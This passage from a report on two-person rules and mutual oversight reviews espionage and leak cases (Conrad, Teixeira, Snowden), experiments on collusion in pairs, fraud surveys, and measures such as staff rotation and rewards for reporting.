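The tip came from Vladimir Vasiliev, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Budapest who was secretly helping the Americans. The New York Times then learned of the investigation, but its reporter agreed to hold the story. West German authorities arrested Conrad on August 23, 1988. The US Justice Department had been unwilling to prosecute without an airtight case, and the CIA wanted to protect its sources.

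Conrad's former colleagues described his approaches only after investigators questioned them. Ramsay eventually told the FBI a great deal, but only once he was under investigation himself. He named Jeffrey Gregory, a soldier he had recruited into the ring. ClearanceJobs (2022) reported that Gregory failed a polygraph test and confessed to filling a flight bag with 20 pounds of classified documents.

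Conrad had received more than $1 million. General Glenn Otis, who had commanded US forces in Europe, testified that the West's defeat "would have been assured" if the Soviets had acted on the plans and launched an all-out war. Conrad died in a German prison in 1998. The four Americans convicted in the United States were sentenced to between 18 and 36 years in prison, but Szabo stayed in Austria and never stood trial in the US.

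### What Teixeira's supervisors knew

Teixeira's colleagues watched him more closely than Conrad's had. They noticed suspicious behaviour on four occasions, and his supervisor learned about it each time, but the information stopped with the supervisor or a little higher up.

Teixeira was a junior computer specialist in the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. The access he needed to maintain top-secret networks also let him read the intelligence they carried. The FBI believes he began posting secret material to an online chat group in February 2022. At first he typed out passages, and from about January 2023 he posted photographs of documents.

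The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) sets out what the unit saw and did:

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira was viewing intelligence on top-secret websites | Told his supervisor but wrote nothing down |
| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and copying something onto a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop taking notes; wrote a memo |
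| October 25, 2022 | At a briefing, he asked very detailed questions and offered answers that seemed to draw on secret material | Ordered him to "cease and desist"; wrote a memo |
| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a memo, told squadron leaders about three of the four incidents, and gave security officials a much weaker account |

Nobody checked what was on the sticky note or whether Teixeira shredded it. The security officials did not investigate because they received neither copies of the memos nor an accurate description of the problem. The FBI arrested Teixeira on April 13, 2023, seven months after the sticky-note incident and 73 days after the last incident. By then the documents had spread well beyond the chat group. The unit's warnings are not known to have helped expose him.

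The warnings may have affected how Teixeira leaked. He reportedly said he had started taking documents home to photograph because he was afraid of being caught transcribing them at work. The photographs began about three months after his supervisors had twice told him to stop. The inspector general does not connect the two, but an insider who is warned informally learns that people are watching and keeps his access.

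#### Reasons for keeping quiet

The Air Force Inspector General found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood that they had to inform security officials and "intentionally failed" to do so. The reason given was fear that the officials might "overreact". As at Malmstrom, the delay may have become a reason to stay silent, because by January 2023 handing over the memos would have revealed that the unit had kept two incidents to itself for months.

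Others in the wing were confused about the rules. Some guidance allowed people to report to their supervisors, although reports involving secrets at this level had to go to a security official. Many assumed that anyone cleared to use the network could read whatever was on it. The unit encouraged this assumption by inviting computer specialists to weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered, which made it seem less unusual for a technician to read intelligence.

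Discipline was also slow. Teixeira was serving on federal orders, so his supervisors had to coordinate any formal punishment with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews, outside Washington. Witnesses said this added delay, and the inspector general thought supervisors might write informal memos to avoid the delay.

Supervision was even weaker at night. Teixeira belonged to a three-person crew that mainly kept the air conditioning running and answered the phones. One member could be alone in part of the building for hours, and nobody monitored what the crew printed. A three-person shift is a weak safeguard if its members' duties do not require them to stay together. Staff told inspectors that they trusted coworkers without checking what those coworkers were entitled to see, left computers unlocked and followed one another through secure doors. These habits look like shared drift across the wing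 rather than a decision by a few supervisors.

#### Silence and complicity

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, ranking from staff sergeant to colonel. Some lost their posts and some received nonjudicial punishment, according to Task & Purpose. The inspector general found that only three people had deliberately withheld what they knew, so most of the 15 were presumably punished for other failures, such as poor supervision.

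Investigators did not treat the three as accomplices. The three had seen Teixeira looking at intelligence he did not need, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone in his supervisory chain knew he was sharing it, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. They intended to avoid a security report, and nothing suggests that they wanted the secrets to get out. The inspector general therefore called Teixeira's alleged actions the primary cause and their silence a contributing factor. The Justice Department handled the criminal investigation, and Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024, after the inspector general had reported.

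The distinction is fair, but it understates what happened in January 2023, when the unit gave security officials the weakened account "after some internal discussion". If several people agreed on that version knowing it was misleading, they colluded to break the reporting rule, though not with Teixeira. The report's published summary does not establish who agreed to what.

The inspector general estimated that a proper report from any one of the three might have shortened the leak by several months. That seems right. Teixeira had already been posting for about five months when colleagues first noticed anything, so prompt reporting would have limited the damage but not prevented the leak.

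### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government ones, tried to rely less on colleagues' willingness to speak up. Snowden, a contractor with administrator's access in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. His colleagues did not expose him, and the NSA learned the scale of the loss only after he had given documents to journalists. He then identified himself publicly, and within weeks the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, promised a two-person rule for system administrators.

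#### Did colleagues share their passwords?

Accounts differ on whether Snowden's colleagues played a part in the breach. The security company Sophos states as fact that he conned them into giving him their login details, but Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his coworkers. The public version of an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General mentions only "various techniques", so it does not settle the matter.

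If the account is true, the colleagues were deceived, but they also broke a basic rule by treating an administrator's request as routine. It would also matter for the design of the new rule, because a person with a colleague's login can act as both of them, as Shetty allegedly could at Punjab National Bank. Requiring two people to enter a server room would not stop someone from using a borrowed password at a desk.

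#### What the auditors found in 2016

The two-person rule became one of 40 changes, together called Secure-the-Net, that the NSA began in June 2013. The version that auditors examined required two people for access to data centres and machine rooms. A separate change added a second stage to administrators' logins, which makes a stolen password harder to use but does not necessarily involve another person.

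In June 2015, the deadline for all 40 measures, the NSA told Congress that it had finished 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven that dealt with privileged access, the special powers that administrators need to run a system. By August 2016 the agency had carried out two of the seven, partly carried out two more, including two-person access, and failed to carry out the other three effectively.

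The auditors saw unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms at three of the four sites they visited. The agency had no guidance on managing the keys and did not supervise people and equipment in the rooms well enough. The rule applied only at the door, so two people might enter together and then work in different aisles, where an insider could open a rack and do damage alone.

The NSA also did not know how many privileged users it needed to control. Before the Snowden breach, it listed them in a manual spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked. After the breach, it made some users reapply for access and used the result as a baseline, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. The number of people authorised to move data with removable media also rose, although the agency had reported that both reductions were complete.

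NSA officials called their progress "a good news story" and argued that no single measure could eliminate the threat. They said the urgency after the breach had forced them to act first and plan later. The auditors accepted that the risk could not be eliminated, but thought the agency should still have worked out how to tell whether each change was finished. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported the findings when a redacted version became public.

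#### Later inspections

In 2019 the NSA's inspector general again found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person access controls, Defense One (2019) reported. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) includes the same finding. It covers the six months to March 2022, nearly nine years after Snowden's disclosures.

The 2022 entry comes from a list of unresolved recommendations, and its wording is almost the same as in 2019, so some of it may describe old inspections. The public version does not give the number of sites at fault. The entry is still good evidence that the agency had not fully enforced the rule. None of these inspections found that two NSA employees had conspired to get around the rule, though at the sites that fell short, an insider might not have needed a partner.

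## What experiments and crime records show about pairs

In laboratory experiments with volunteers and small sums of money, researchers can compare how one person and two people respond to the same temptation, which nobody can do at a real vault or launch centre. Several researchers have found that people who decide together take bribes or lie for money more often than people who decide alone, although the result depends a good deal on the rules of the experiment.

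### A bribery game with one official or two

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran a bribery game with 192 participants in Munich, using instructions that did not hint at corruption. In each round, a client with 12 points could send some of them to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who rejected the transfer kept only the amount the client had sent, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted it kept the full tripled amount and then chose whether to return the favour. Returning it cost the official 4 points, earned the client 16 and took 24 from the public. Four other participants played the public, except in two of the eight sessions, where a donation to Doctors Without Borders took their place.

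A purely selfish official would take the money and do nothing in return, so a client who foresaw this would send nothing. Standard game theory therefore predicts no corrupt deals, even though the same people played together for ten rounds. But lone officials completed 25 percent of the possible deals.

Schikora then put two officials in charge. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they learned each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, either official could stop the deal by refusing.

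Pairs of officials completed 47 percent of deals when each official got as much from a bribe as a lone official would have, and 42 percent when they had to split it. Clients sent larger bribes in the split version, which probably offset some of the effect of splitting. If each official had agreed to 25 percent of deals independently of the other, pairs would have completed about 6 percent.

Correlation between the officials' choices cannot by itself explain these results, because two people who each say yes 25 percent of the time can both say yes at most 25 percent of the time. Being in a pair must have made the officials more willing to take part.

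Most of the change came after the first vote. When the incentives were equal, both officials immediately said yes to 24 percent of deals, so if the first votes had been final and one refusal had blocked a deal, corruption would have been about as common as among lone officials. The officials disagreed at first on another 32 percent. The one who refused could have blocked the deal, but 73 percent of these disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When the officials split the bribe, 53 percent of initial disagreements ended that way.

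Their messages help explain why. Schikora divided them into 132 statements, of which 56 percent were about getting more money out of the client over time and 12 percent mentioned harm to others. In more than three-quarters of the situations where someone raised that harm, an argument for playing along with the client followed, and 82 percent of those situations ended in a corrupt deal.

Pairs were also shrewder about which bribes they rewarded. Schikora estimated that they completed 9 percent of deals when the bribe was 2 points, compared with 15 percent for lone officials. When the bribe was 9 points, pairs completed 89 percent and lone officials 64 percent. Turning down small bribes and reliably rewarding large ones is a good way to get a client to pay more.

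The experiment did not separate the effect of the messages from the effect of learning how the partner had voted. The corrupt act also meant keeping a bargain with a client, so the pairs did better partly by resisting the temptation to cheat that client. The game is therefore a fair model of Punjab National Bank, where the same customers came back for years, but a poorer model of a single theft from a vault.

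### Talk and split votes

In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Frank, Li and colleagues (2015) found that groups in China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, both when they offered bribes and when they received them. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that requiring two bribers to agree had no effect in a single round but led to fewer bribes when the game was repeated. This is the best evidence for the four-eyes principle from a bribery game, but it does not directly test a pair of approvers.

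Horten (2018), a master's student at the University of Passau, noticed another difference. Participants could talk to each other in the two experiments that found more corruption but not in the one that found less. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* reports an experiment testing whether talking was the reason. The 177 participants played five rounds in groups of three, with new partners each time. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, which went through only if both accepted. A successful bribe doubled the earnings of all three. The officials decided without talking in one version and could chat for 30 seconds first in the other.

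Individual officials accepted 50 percent of bribes without chat and 52 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The pairs changed much more:

| What the two officials did | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| One accepted and one refused | 50% | 21% |
| Both refused | 25% | 38% |

Without chat, the officials' choices had a correlation of about 0, so adding a second official halved the number of successful bribes, as expected if they chose independently. With chat, the correlation was 0.58, and there were less than half as many split votes, in which one approver stops something the other would have allowed.

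Horten's pairs still let through fewer bribes than either official would have accepted alone, whereas Schikora's let through more. One likely reason is that Horten's participants changed partners every round and had no lasting relationship with a client to protect. They also wrote short messages, mostly to say what they meant to do or to ask what their partner would do. In Passau, chat seems to have helped people coordinate more than it changed their minds.

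The evidence that chat increased corruption overall is weaker. Firms offered bribes 54 percent of the time when the officials could chat, compared with 67 percent when they could not. Bribes succeeded in 22 percent of all opportunities with chat and 17 percent without it, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

This was a seminar paper, and participants received snacks and drinks instead of money. To represent the harm to society, the experimenter tore up a blank sheet of paper for each successful bribe. The experiment clearly illustrates how a conversation can make two approvers less independent without making either less honest, but the effect might be much larger or smaller among people with more to lose.

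### Dice games and contagion

In 2015, Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi introduced a dice game that resembles preparing and approving a payment. The first player rolls a die in private and reports the number. The second player sees the report, rolls another die in private and reports its number. If the numbers match, each player earns that many euros. Otherwise, both get nothing. Honest pairs would match one time in six. Pairs reported far more matches than that, and people lied more in the game than in a version they played alone.

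*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 34 papers on this dice game and 20 other tasks, with 10,923 participants. In versions of the game that paid both partners equally, second players reported a match 52 percent of the time on average. Pairs reported a double six, the most profitable result, in 28 percent of rounds instead of the expected 3 percent.

Most groups could have lied more than they did. Leib and colleagues put every task on a scale from 0 (honest reporting) to 100 (the most profitable lie available), and the average across experimental conditions was 36.

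Second players were much more likely to lie blatantly when their partners did. About 18 percent of first players reported a six in every round, which is practically impossible without lying. In 68 percent of those pairs, the second player reported a match every time, compared with 26 percent of the other pairs. Both players were blatant liars in 12 percent of all pairs, twice what independence would predict, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34.

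The experimenters had assigned the roles at random, so in most of these studies liars had not chosen each other as partners. But matching a six also pays more than matching a two, so some of the apparent contagion may have been temptation by the larger payoff.

Lying also increased over repeated rounds, even after the researchers accounted for how much the second player stood to gain. The increase was slow, with first players' average reports rising by about a sixth of a point over 20 rounds. This is a slight shared drift, far smaller than the change that missile officers described between arriving at their first base and helping others cheat.

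The opening move was a much stronger signal. Pairs in which the first player began with a six scored 52 on the honesty scale, compared with 20 for the rest. Leib and colleagues' recommendation to act on early signs of wrongdoing seems sensible, but an opening six may mostly identify people who would have lied anyway, and some honest players roll one.

A few of the other comparisons bear on how organisations set up mutual watch:

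- **Size.** Groups of three lied about as much as groups of two. Too few studies varied the size to rule out a modest effect, and hardly any used larger groups.
- **Deciding together.** Groups that reached one joint decision scored 50, compared with 33 for groups whose members acted in turn. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the evidence for this gap was weak.
- **Setting.** Groups scored 47 in laboratories but only 13 in studies outside them. Most of the outside studies used the same sort of games. One instead watched whether pairs of restaurant diners returned extra change.
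- **Selection.** Gross and De Dreu classified people as rule followers or rule violators before pairing them. Pairs of rule followers scored 16, and pairs of rule violators scored 41.

The last comparison is the closest these experiments come to vetting. It suggests that screening for people who follow rules can remove much of the joint dishonesty, but not all of it.

### When the lie has a visible victim

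In most dice-game experiments, lying harms only the experimenter, whom participants may not see as much of a victim. Castillo, Choo and Grimm (2020), in *Are groups really more dishonest than individuals?*, used a game in which the experimenter was not the only one to lose. Participants watched a video of a die roll and reported the number. Higher numbers generally paid more. Some participants played alone, while others played in groups of three who could chat and were paid only if they all reported the same number.

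In some sessions, every extra euro a participant claimed came out of a donation to a local charity whose members perform as clowns for children in hospital. In others, the charity also received the reports and chat messages, without names.

| Who lost money | Individuals who over-reported | Groups that over-reported |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | 40% | 67% |
| The charity | 37% | 43% |
| The charity, which also saw the reports | 27% | 28% |

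The charity had a large effect on groups and little on individuals. Castillo and colleagues found that the chats contained fewer arguments for lying when the charity stood to lose. People who might have lied on their own were apparently reluctant to suggest it to others.

A visible victim removed the extra dishonesty that came from deciding together, which counts against the idea that groups are generally more dishonest. But the groups still lied about as often as individuals. If three people each had a 37 percent chance of lying and decided independently, all three would lie about 5 percent of the time. The groups lied 43 percent of the time, so they did not provide the protection expected from three independent people.

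Each condition also had only about 30 groups or individuals. Other evidence on how victims affect dishonesty is mixed. Schikora found no significant change in behaviour when Doctors Without Borders bore the cost, but the test had so few sessions that it could have missed a sizeable effect. Across the studies Leib and colleagues combined, harm to a third party lowered dishonesty by about 18 points on their scale. The effect was strong when group members reported simultaneously, but there was no reliable effect when they decided jointly or one after the other, which is how most two-person approvals work.

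If victims do matter, that is one more reason to think the officers who shared test answers at Malmstrom would still have stopped a colleague from tampering with a missile.

### When partners can cheat each other

Besides worrying about an honest colleague, real accomplices have to worry that one of them will take the money and disappear. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) added this risk to the dice game, which 378 students in Rome played in fixed groups of six for 30 rounds.

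Each student could stay out and receive 2 points or enter and look for a partner. As before, both players earned points if their numbers matched. But if the second player reported exactly one less than the first, the second player took the combined total and the first got nothing. A selfish second player would undercut any report above one, so anyone who expected this should have stayed out.

Students chose to collaborate 82 to 84 percent of the time when they could see only their current partner's last report. When they could see everyone's last report in the group, they chose to collaborate 94 percent of the time and betrayed each other least. People who had lied more in an earlier solo task were more likely to betray a partner, but individual traits generally did not predict who chose to collaborate.

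Andrighetto and colleagues found that whether people lied more in this game than alone depended on the player's role, the round and how much the players knew about each other. By chance, the best-informed groups contained more experienced participants, who had been less honest beforehand, but the researchers got similar results after adjusting for this.

Distrust can therefore protect an organisation, but the protection weakens as potential accomplices learn more about each other. Custodians who have worked the same shifts for years know far more about their colleagues than the best-informed students did. The sociologist Diego Gambetta suggests that criminals can also make a partner reliable by exchanging compromising information, so that each has something to hold over the other. Roderick Ramsay ended up in a similar position in the Conrad ring, because he could not report Clyde Conrad without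 exposing himself.

### What fraud records count

The crimes on record involved real money and a real risk of prison. The largest collection on fraud by employees comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. One person acted alone in 51 percent of cases, with a median loss of $55,000. Two people acted together in 18 percent, with a median loss of $125,000, and three or more in 31 percent, with a median loss of $324,000.

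ACFE suggests that groups take more partly because they can get around controls that would stop one person. That is plausible, but pairs could also take more simply because there are two of them. Split evenly, the $125,000 figure for pairs is $62,500 each, only slightly more than the typical lone fraudster took. Causation could also run the other way, since an ambitious fraud may need more people.

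Other employees made up 48 percent of the accomplices, vendors 29 percent and customers 11 percent. The median loss was $200,000 when employees colluded with each other, $240,000 with vendors and $372,000 with customers. A second signature inside the organisation does not remove the temptation to collude with a supplier, though an honest second signatory may still spot a false invoice.

The survey is more encouraging about detection than the cases of Malmstrom, Punjab National Bank and the Walker ring, because it does show that employees report each other. Tips exposed 43 percent of frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided 55 percent of those tips, so their tips exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds. However, these figures combine lone and joint frauds, and "employee" could mean the fraudster's closest partner or someone in another department.

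The contrast arises partly because a scheme that a colleague reports at once seldom makes headlines. Most well-known failures of mutual oversight therefore involve watchers who stayed silent for years. These cases are useful for studying how silence can last, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

ACFE's sample is selective too. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, which favours schemes that take several people. The share of cases involving collusion also ranged from 33 to 72 percent across regions, so the overall figure depends heavily on where the examiners work.

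### RAND's insider crimes

Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues (1990) looked for cases closer to nuclear theft. In *Insider Crime*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Energy, they examined 62 crimes in which employees robbed, burgled or otherwise harmed their employers. None of the targets had security equivalent to a nuclear site's. Most of the crimes succeeded because the insider exploited an existing lapse, and few needed much planning.

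In a study by Hoffman and colleagues, guards were responsible for 41 percent of the crimes against guarded targets. Bunn and Sagan, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describe this as a share of thefts, but the study covered crimes of all kinds. The figure does not establish that guards are more likely than other employees to steal, because the study does not compare the number of guilty guards with the number employed. Guards also have unusual access, often at night.

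Groups of insiders committed about 10 percent of the crimes, or roughly six of the 62. This share is uncertain because the sample omits 35 of the 97 incidents the researchers began with. They dropped 22, mostly because the case was unsolved or too little was public, and lost 13 more because the organisations would not cooperate. Most of the refusals came from banks and armoured-car companies. The true share among all 97 could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if none of the missing cases was an insider conspiracy, to 42 percent, if all of them were.

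Hoffman and colleagues were open about this weakness. They called their sample selective and said that it did not represent all conspiracies.

The 10 percent in this study and the 49 percent in ACFE's differ partly because RAND put employees who worked with outsiders in a separate category, while ACFE counts a supplier or customer who took part as another perpetrator.

### Why neither gives a rate for vetted custodians

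To estimate the risk of collusion, an organisation would need to know how many pairs of custodians had the chance to collude and how many did. Crime records include only some of the pairs that did. Andrighetto and colleagues make a similar point about profiles of fraudsters, which may partly reflect who works in a company and who gets caught.

It isn't clear whether crime records overstate or understate the share of frauds that are joint. Each extra accomplice might talk, which makes a conspiracy easier to discover, but accomplices can also approve each other's work and hide the evidence. Suppose that 20 percent of all frauds are joint and that investigators find 30 percent of the lone ones. A third of the known cases will be joint if investigators find 60 percent of the joint frauds, but only 11 percent will be if they find 15 percent.

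Custodians with a clean record may still pose some risk of collusion. If 1,000 pairs worked for ten years without a known case, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 3 cases per 10,000 pairs per year. That limit assumes that any collusion would have been noticed, but inspections can miss it. Malmstrom Air Force Base had passed inspections while its missile officers were texting each other test answers.

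Students are also a poor substitute for trusted custodians, because they had not been screened and played for sums that rarely exceeded $50. Leib and colleagues deliberately excluded experiments that punished lying. In Schikora's and Horten's games, the official could block the deal by refusing but had nobody to report the partner to. These games therefore provide little evidence about reporting, which is half the purpose of having custodians watch each other.

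Vetted custodians are probably more honest than the students, and a serious breach could send them to prison, so each should be much less likely to go along with one. But custodians share bosses, routines and years of favours, while most of the students were anonymous to each other, so custodians' failures should be more correlated.

The second difference could cancel much of the benefit of the first. If each custodian would go along with a wrongful act once in 1,000 times, two independent custodians would both do so once in a million. With the correlation of 0.34 from the dice game, both would do so about once in 2,900. That correlation came from people who mostly had no relationship outside the game, and none of these studies measured it among colleagues with access to anything dangerous.

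## Measures that keep watchers independent

An organisation can weaken some of the ties that make custodians fail together, and the common-cause formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If each watcher has a 1% chance of failing and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, a pair fails together with probability 0.00108. Halving the shared part to 0.05 lowers this to 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00059, while adding a third watcher of the same kind lowers the probability that all of them fail only to 0.00100. Halving each watcher's failure rate instead would do slightly better, at 0.00052, but custodians who have already passed vetting and training may not have much room to improve.

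Nobody seems to have measured how much any particular measure reduces the failures that real custodians share. The evidence comes from student experiments, company audits, fraud surveys and a few cases.

### Changing who works with whom

In 1998 the German government ordered its departments to rotate staff regularly in posts exposed to corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea at the University of Bonn with a 30-round bribery game much like Schikora's. A firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the game's currency, which the experimenter tripled if the official accepted. The official then made either an honest decision, which gave both players 36 talers, or a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and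 drop out.

Abbink tested staff rotation in a bribery game by drawing new pairs every round for 54 participants. In an earlier experiment with the same game, 18 pairs had stayed together throughout. With rotation, the average bribe offered fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of rounds ending in a corrupt decision fell from 43.3 percent to 14.3 percent. Abbink's 2004 article, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, concludes that rotation reduces corruption.

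Under rotation, officials rejected bribes about as often as before, but they more often took the money and did nothing for it, since the firm could not reward them in the next round. Firms therefore had less reason to offer bribes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* also found that officials returned the favour less often to strangers. In a later experiment, *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), officials had committed themselves to reciprocating any bribe they took, so firms did not have to fear being cheated. Rotation then made no difference to how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them.

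These experiments separate the official from the person paying, as Punjab National Bank would have done by moving Gokulnath Shetty after three years. They do not test two watchers who supervise each other. They also draw new pairs every round, which is far more drastic than moving someone every few years.

Random pairing is much less useful against a theft that takes a single shift than against a scheme that needs the same two custodians together every day. Suppose ten custodians work in five pairs, drawn afresh each day, and two of the ten are conspirators. The conspirators have a 1 in 9 chance of being paired on any given day, and a 97 percent chance of being paired at least once in 30 working days. The chance that they are paired five days running is about 1 in 59,000. The schedule has to stay secret until the last moment, so custodians cannot plan their weeks.

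Rotating people also doesn't remove the incentive created by a bonus they all share, and it can spread bad habits. At Malmstrom, young officers learned to cheat from the senior officers they sat beside, so they might have learned sooner if they had changed partners more often.

The Russian military takes nearly the opposite approach to rotation. Moon, who managed American assistance to the 12th Main Directorate, describes the branch in *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability*. It looks after Russia's nuclear warheads, and its staff generally spend most of their careers at one remote base, in housing tied to the job, and often stay after retiring. Neighbours who have known each other for 20 years would quickly notice a stranger or a change in someone's behaviour, but they might be reluctant to report it, as the Malmstrom officers were. Moon gives no figures on how often they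 report such things.

### Two weeks away from the desk

Compulsory leave separates partners long enough for someone else to look at their work. In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the Federal Reserve tells US banks to keep employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Its reasoning is that most embezzlers must be constantly present to hide what they are doing.

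For a mandatory holiday to work as a check, the bank must cut off the absent employee's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out instructions the employee sends in. Another person has to do the daily work, and the absence should last long enough for pending transactions to clear. The Federal Reserve allows small banks to rotate assignments continuously instead, because they may not have enough staff to cover a long absence.

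At Punjab National Bank, a two-week absence would have been far too short for the guarantees to fall due. But at the rate the branch was issuing them in early 2017, a stand-in for Shetty would have received around 20 improper requests in that time. The stand-in would have had to come from outside the branch, since Shetty's actual successor also issued guarantees without approval.

ACFE compared frauds at organisations that had various controls with frauds at organisations that did not:

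| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
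| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |

The first row does not show that rotation and leave reduce losses, because organisations that have one control tend to have others and are probably better run in general. In the same table, losses are also halved where there is a code of conduct, and it is hard to believe that a document most employees never reread causes that. The figures are still mildly encouraging about leave, which only 27 percent of the organisations had.

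### Audit partners and the loss of expertise

The best field evidence on rotation comes from company audits. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit and the partner who reviews the work must both step down after five years and stay away for five more. The rule is meant to bring in a newcomer who will take a fresh look at accounts that the old partner had stopped questioning.

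Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, studied 3,852 changes of partner at six large US audit firms between 2008 and 2014. They found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five years and little sign that newcomers did better, except that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change. The drawbacks were clearer, as audits took more hours in a new partner's first year while fees fell.

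To avoid losing knowledge about large and complicated clients, audit firms seem to have had the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one before the handover. The published version by Gipper and colleagues describes such efforts to prevent disruption as costly. Shadowing helps the new partner learn about the client, but it can also pass on shared drift by giving the old partner a chance to explain why everyone skips a certain check.

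A study of China was much more favourable to mandatory rotation. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, could see when an auditor had made a client correct its earnings, because Chinese audit firms have to report the pre-audit figures. CUHK Business School's piece of the same title gives the sample as 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010. Corrections were more common in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Departing partners apparently required more corrections because they knew a colleague would soon read the accounts. ACCA (2018), the accountants' professional body, reports that the new partners did not reverse their predecessors' final corrections, so these were probably not just differences of opinion.

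Both countries used a five-year limit, so its length does not explain the difference. The Chinese researchers had a more direct measure of what auditors caught. American auditors also face strict inspections and expensive lawsuits, which may keep them careful without rotation. If that explains the difference, rotation would help most where other checks are weak. Earlier studies had found that rotation helped, had no effect, or did harm, so neither result can be applied to custodians with certainty.

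The effect on departing partners is the most useful finding for custody. A custodian who knows that a stranger will count the safe's contents next month has a reason to correct any problems now, even if the stranger is not good at counting.

Replacing both partners at once gave a more independent look. Gipper and colleagues found that it was also more disruptive than replacing one, and that companies were more likely to announce a correction in the new team's first year. Commanders in West Germany kept Clyde Conrad in post because he knew the war plans better than anyone. His departure would have been a serious loss, which is why organizations so often make exceptions to rotation rules.

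### Paying a watcher more than a colleague can

Rotation separates partners, but an organisation can also leave them together and reward reporting more than silence. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, first circulated in 1985 and published in revised form in 1986.

In the model, a principal owns the organisation, an agent does the work, and a supervisor can see things about the work that the principal cannot. If the supervisor and agent have no private dealings, a supervisor on a fixed salary gains nothing by lying, so the principal can believe the reports and reward or punish the agent accordingly.

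A bad report costs the agent money, so an agent who can secretly reward the supervisor will pay to suppress it, and a supervisor on a fixed salary will accept. In Tirole's example, a supervisor tests a sample of parts for faults while the principal sees only that the parts arrived. If the principal docks the supervisor's pay for each faulty part, hoping the supervisor will pass the penalty on to the agent, the two agree to report fewer faults and share the savings. The supervisor is then worthless to the principal unless the principal can observe something else that reflects the quality of the work.

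In the 1986 version the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. The principal can then buy the evidence by paying more for a report than the agent could pay for silence. For example, with invented figures, suppose a custodian could make $300,000 by copying a secret file:

1. The custodian could offer the second watcher up to $300,000, so a reward for reporting must exceed that.
2. Secret money is hard to spend. If each dollar of a bribe is worth only 60 cents to the watcher, the most tempting offer is worth $180,000.
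3. If a watcher who takes the bribe also has a 5 percent chance of exposure, at a cost of $1 million, the bribe is worth $50,000 less, or $130,000.

Any reward above $130,000 therefore exceeds the custodian's best possible offer. The organisation would rarely have to pay it, because a custodian who knows about the reward won't make one. But this doesn't work when the stakes are very large. Punjab National Bank had $1 billion in outstanding guarantees, and the customers could have outbid any reward the bank could plausibly have paid.

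Most favours between colleagues are non-monetary. Tirole lists affection, respect, a quiet life on the shop floor and a later job offer. Affection is much harder for a principal to forbid than cash payments. Because such favours depend on a continuing relationship, Tirole's main remedy is to keep relationships short, for example by using mobile officials or outside consultants. This theory underlies Abbink's experiment and banking supervisors' practice of rotating their examiners.

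Large rewards can also corrupt the watcher. Someone who can forge evidence might frame an innocent colleague to collect a $130,000 reward, or demand money not to. In ACFE's survey, the 14 percent of organisations that rewarded whistleblowers found frauds sooner than other organisations did, but their losses were only slightly smaller.

A cheaper way to encourage reporting is to make its consequences less severe. Jack Teixeira's supervisors kept quiet for fear that security officials would overreact. Moon reports that the 12th Main Directorate screened people for alcohol, drugs and stress just before an operation, and that someone who failed usually just missed that operation, unless a follow-up investigation found something more serious. American personnel faced losing their posts, and possibly criminal charges. People would probably report a hungover friend more readily under the Russian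 system, although Moon describes the screening and not what colleagues did. The drawback is that a drinking problem can go on for longer.

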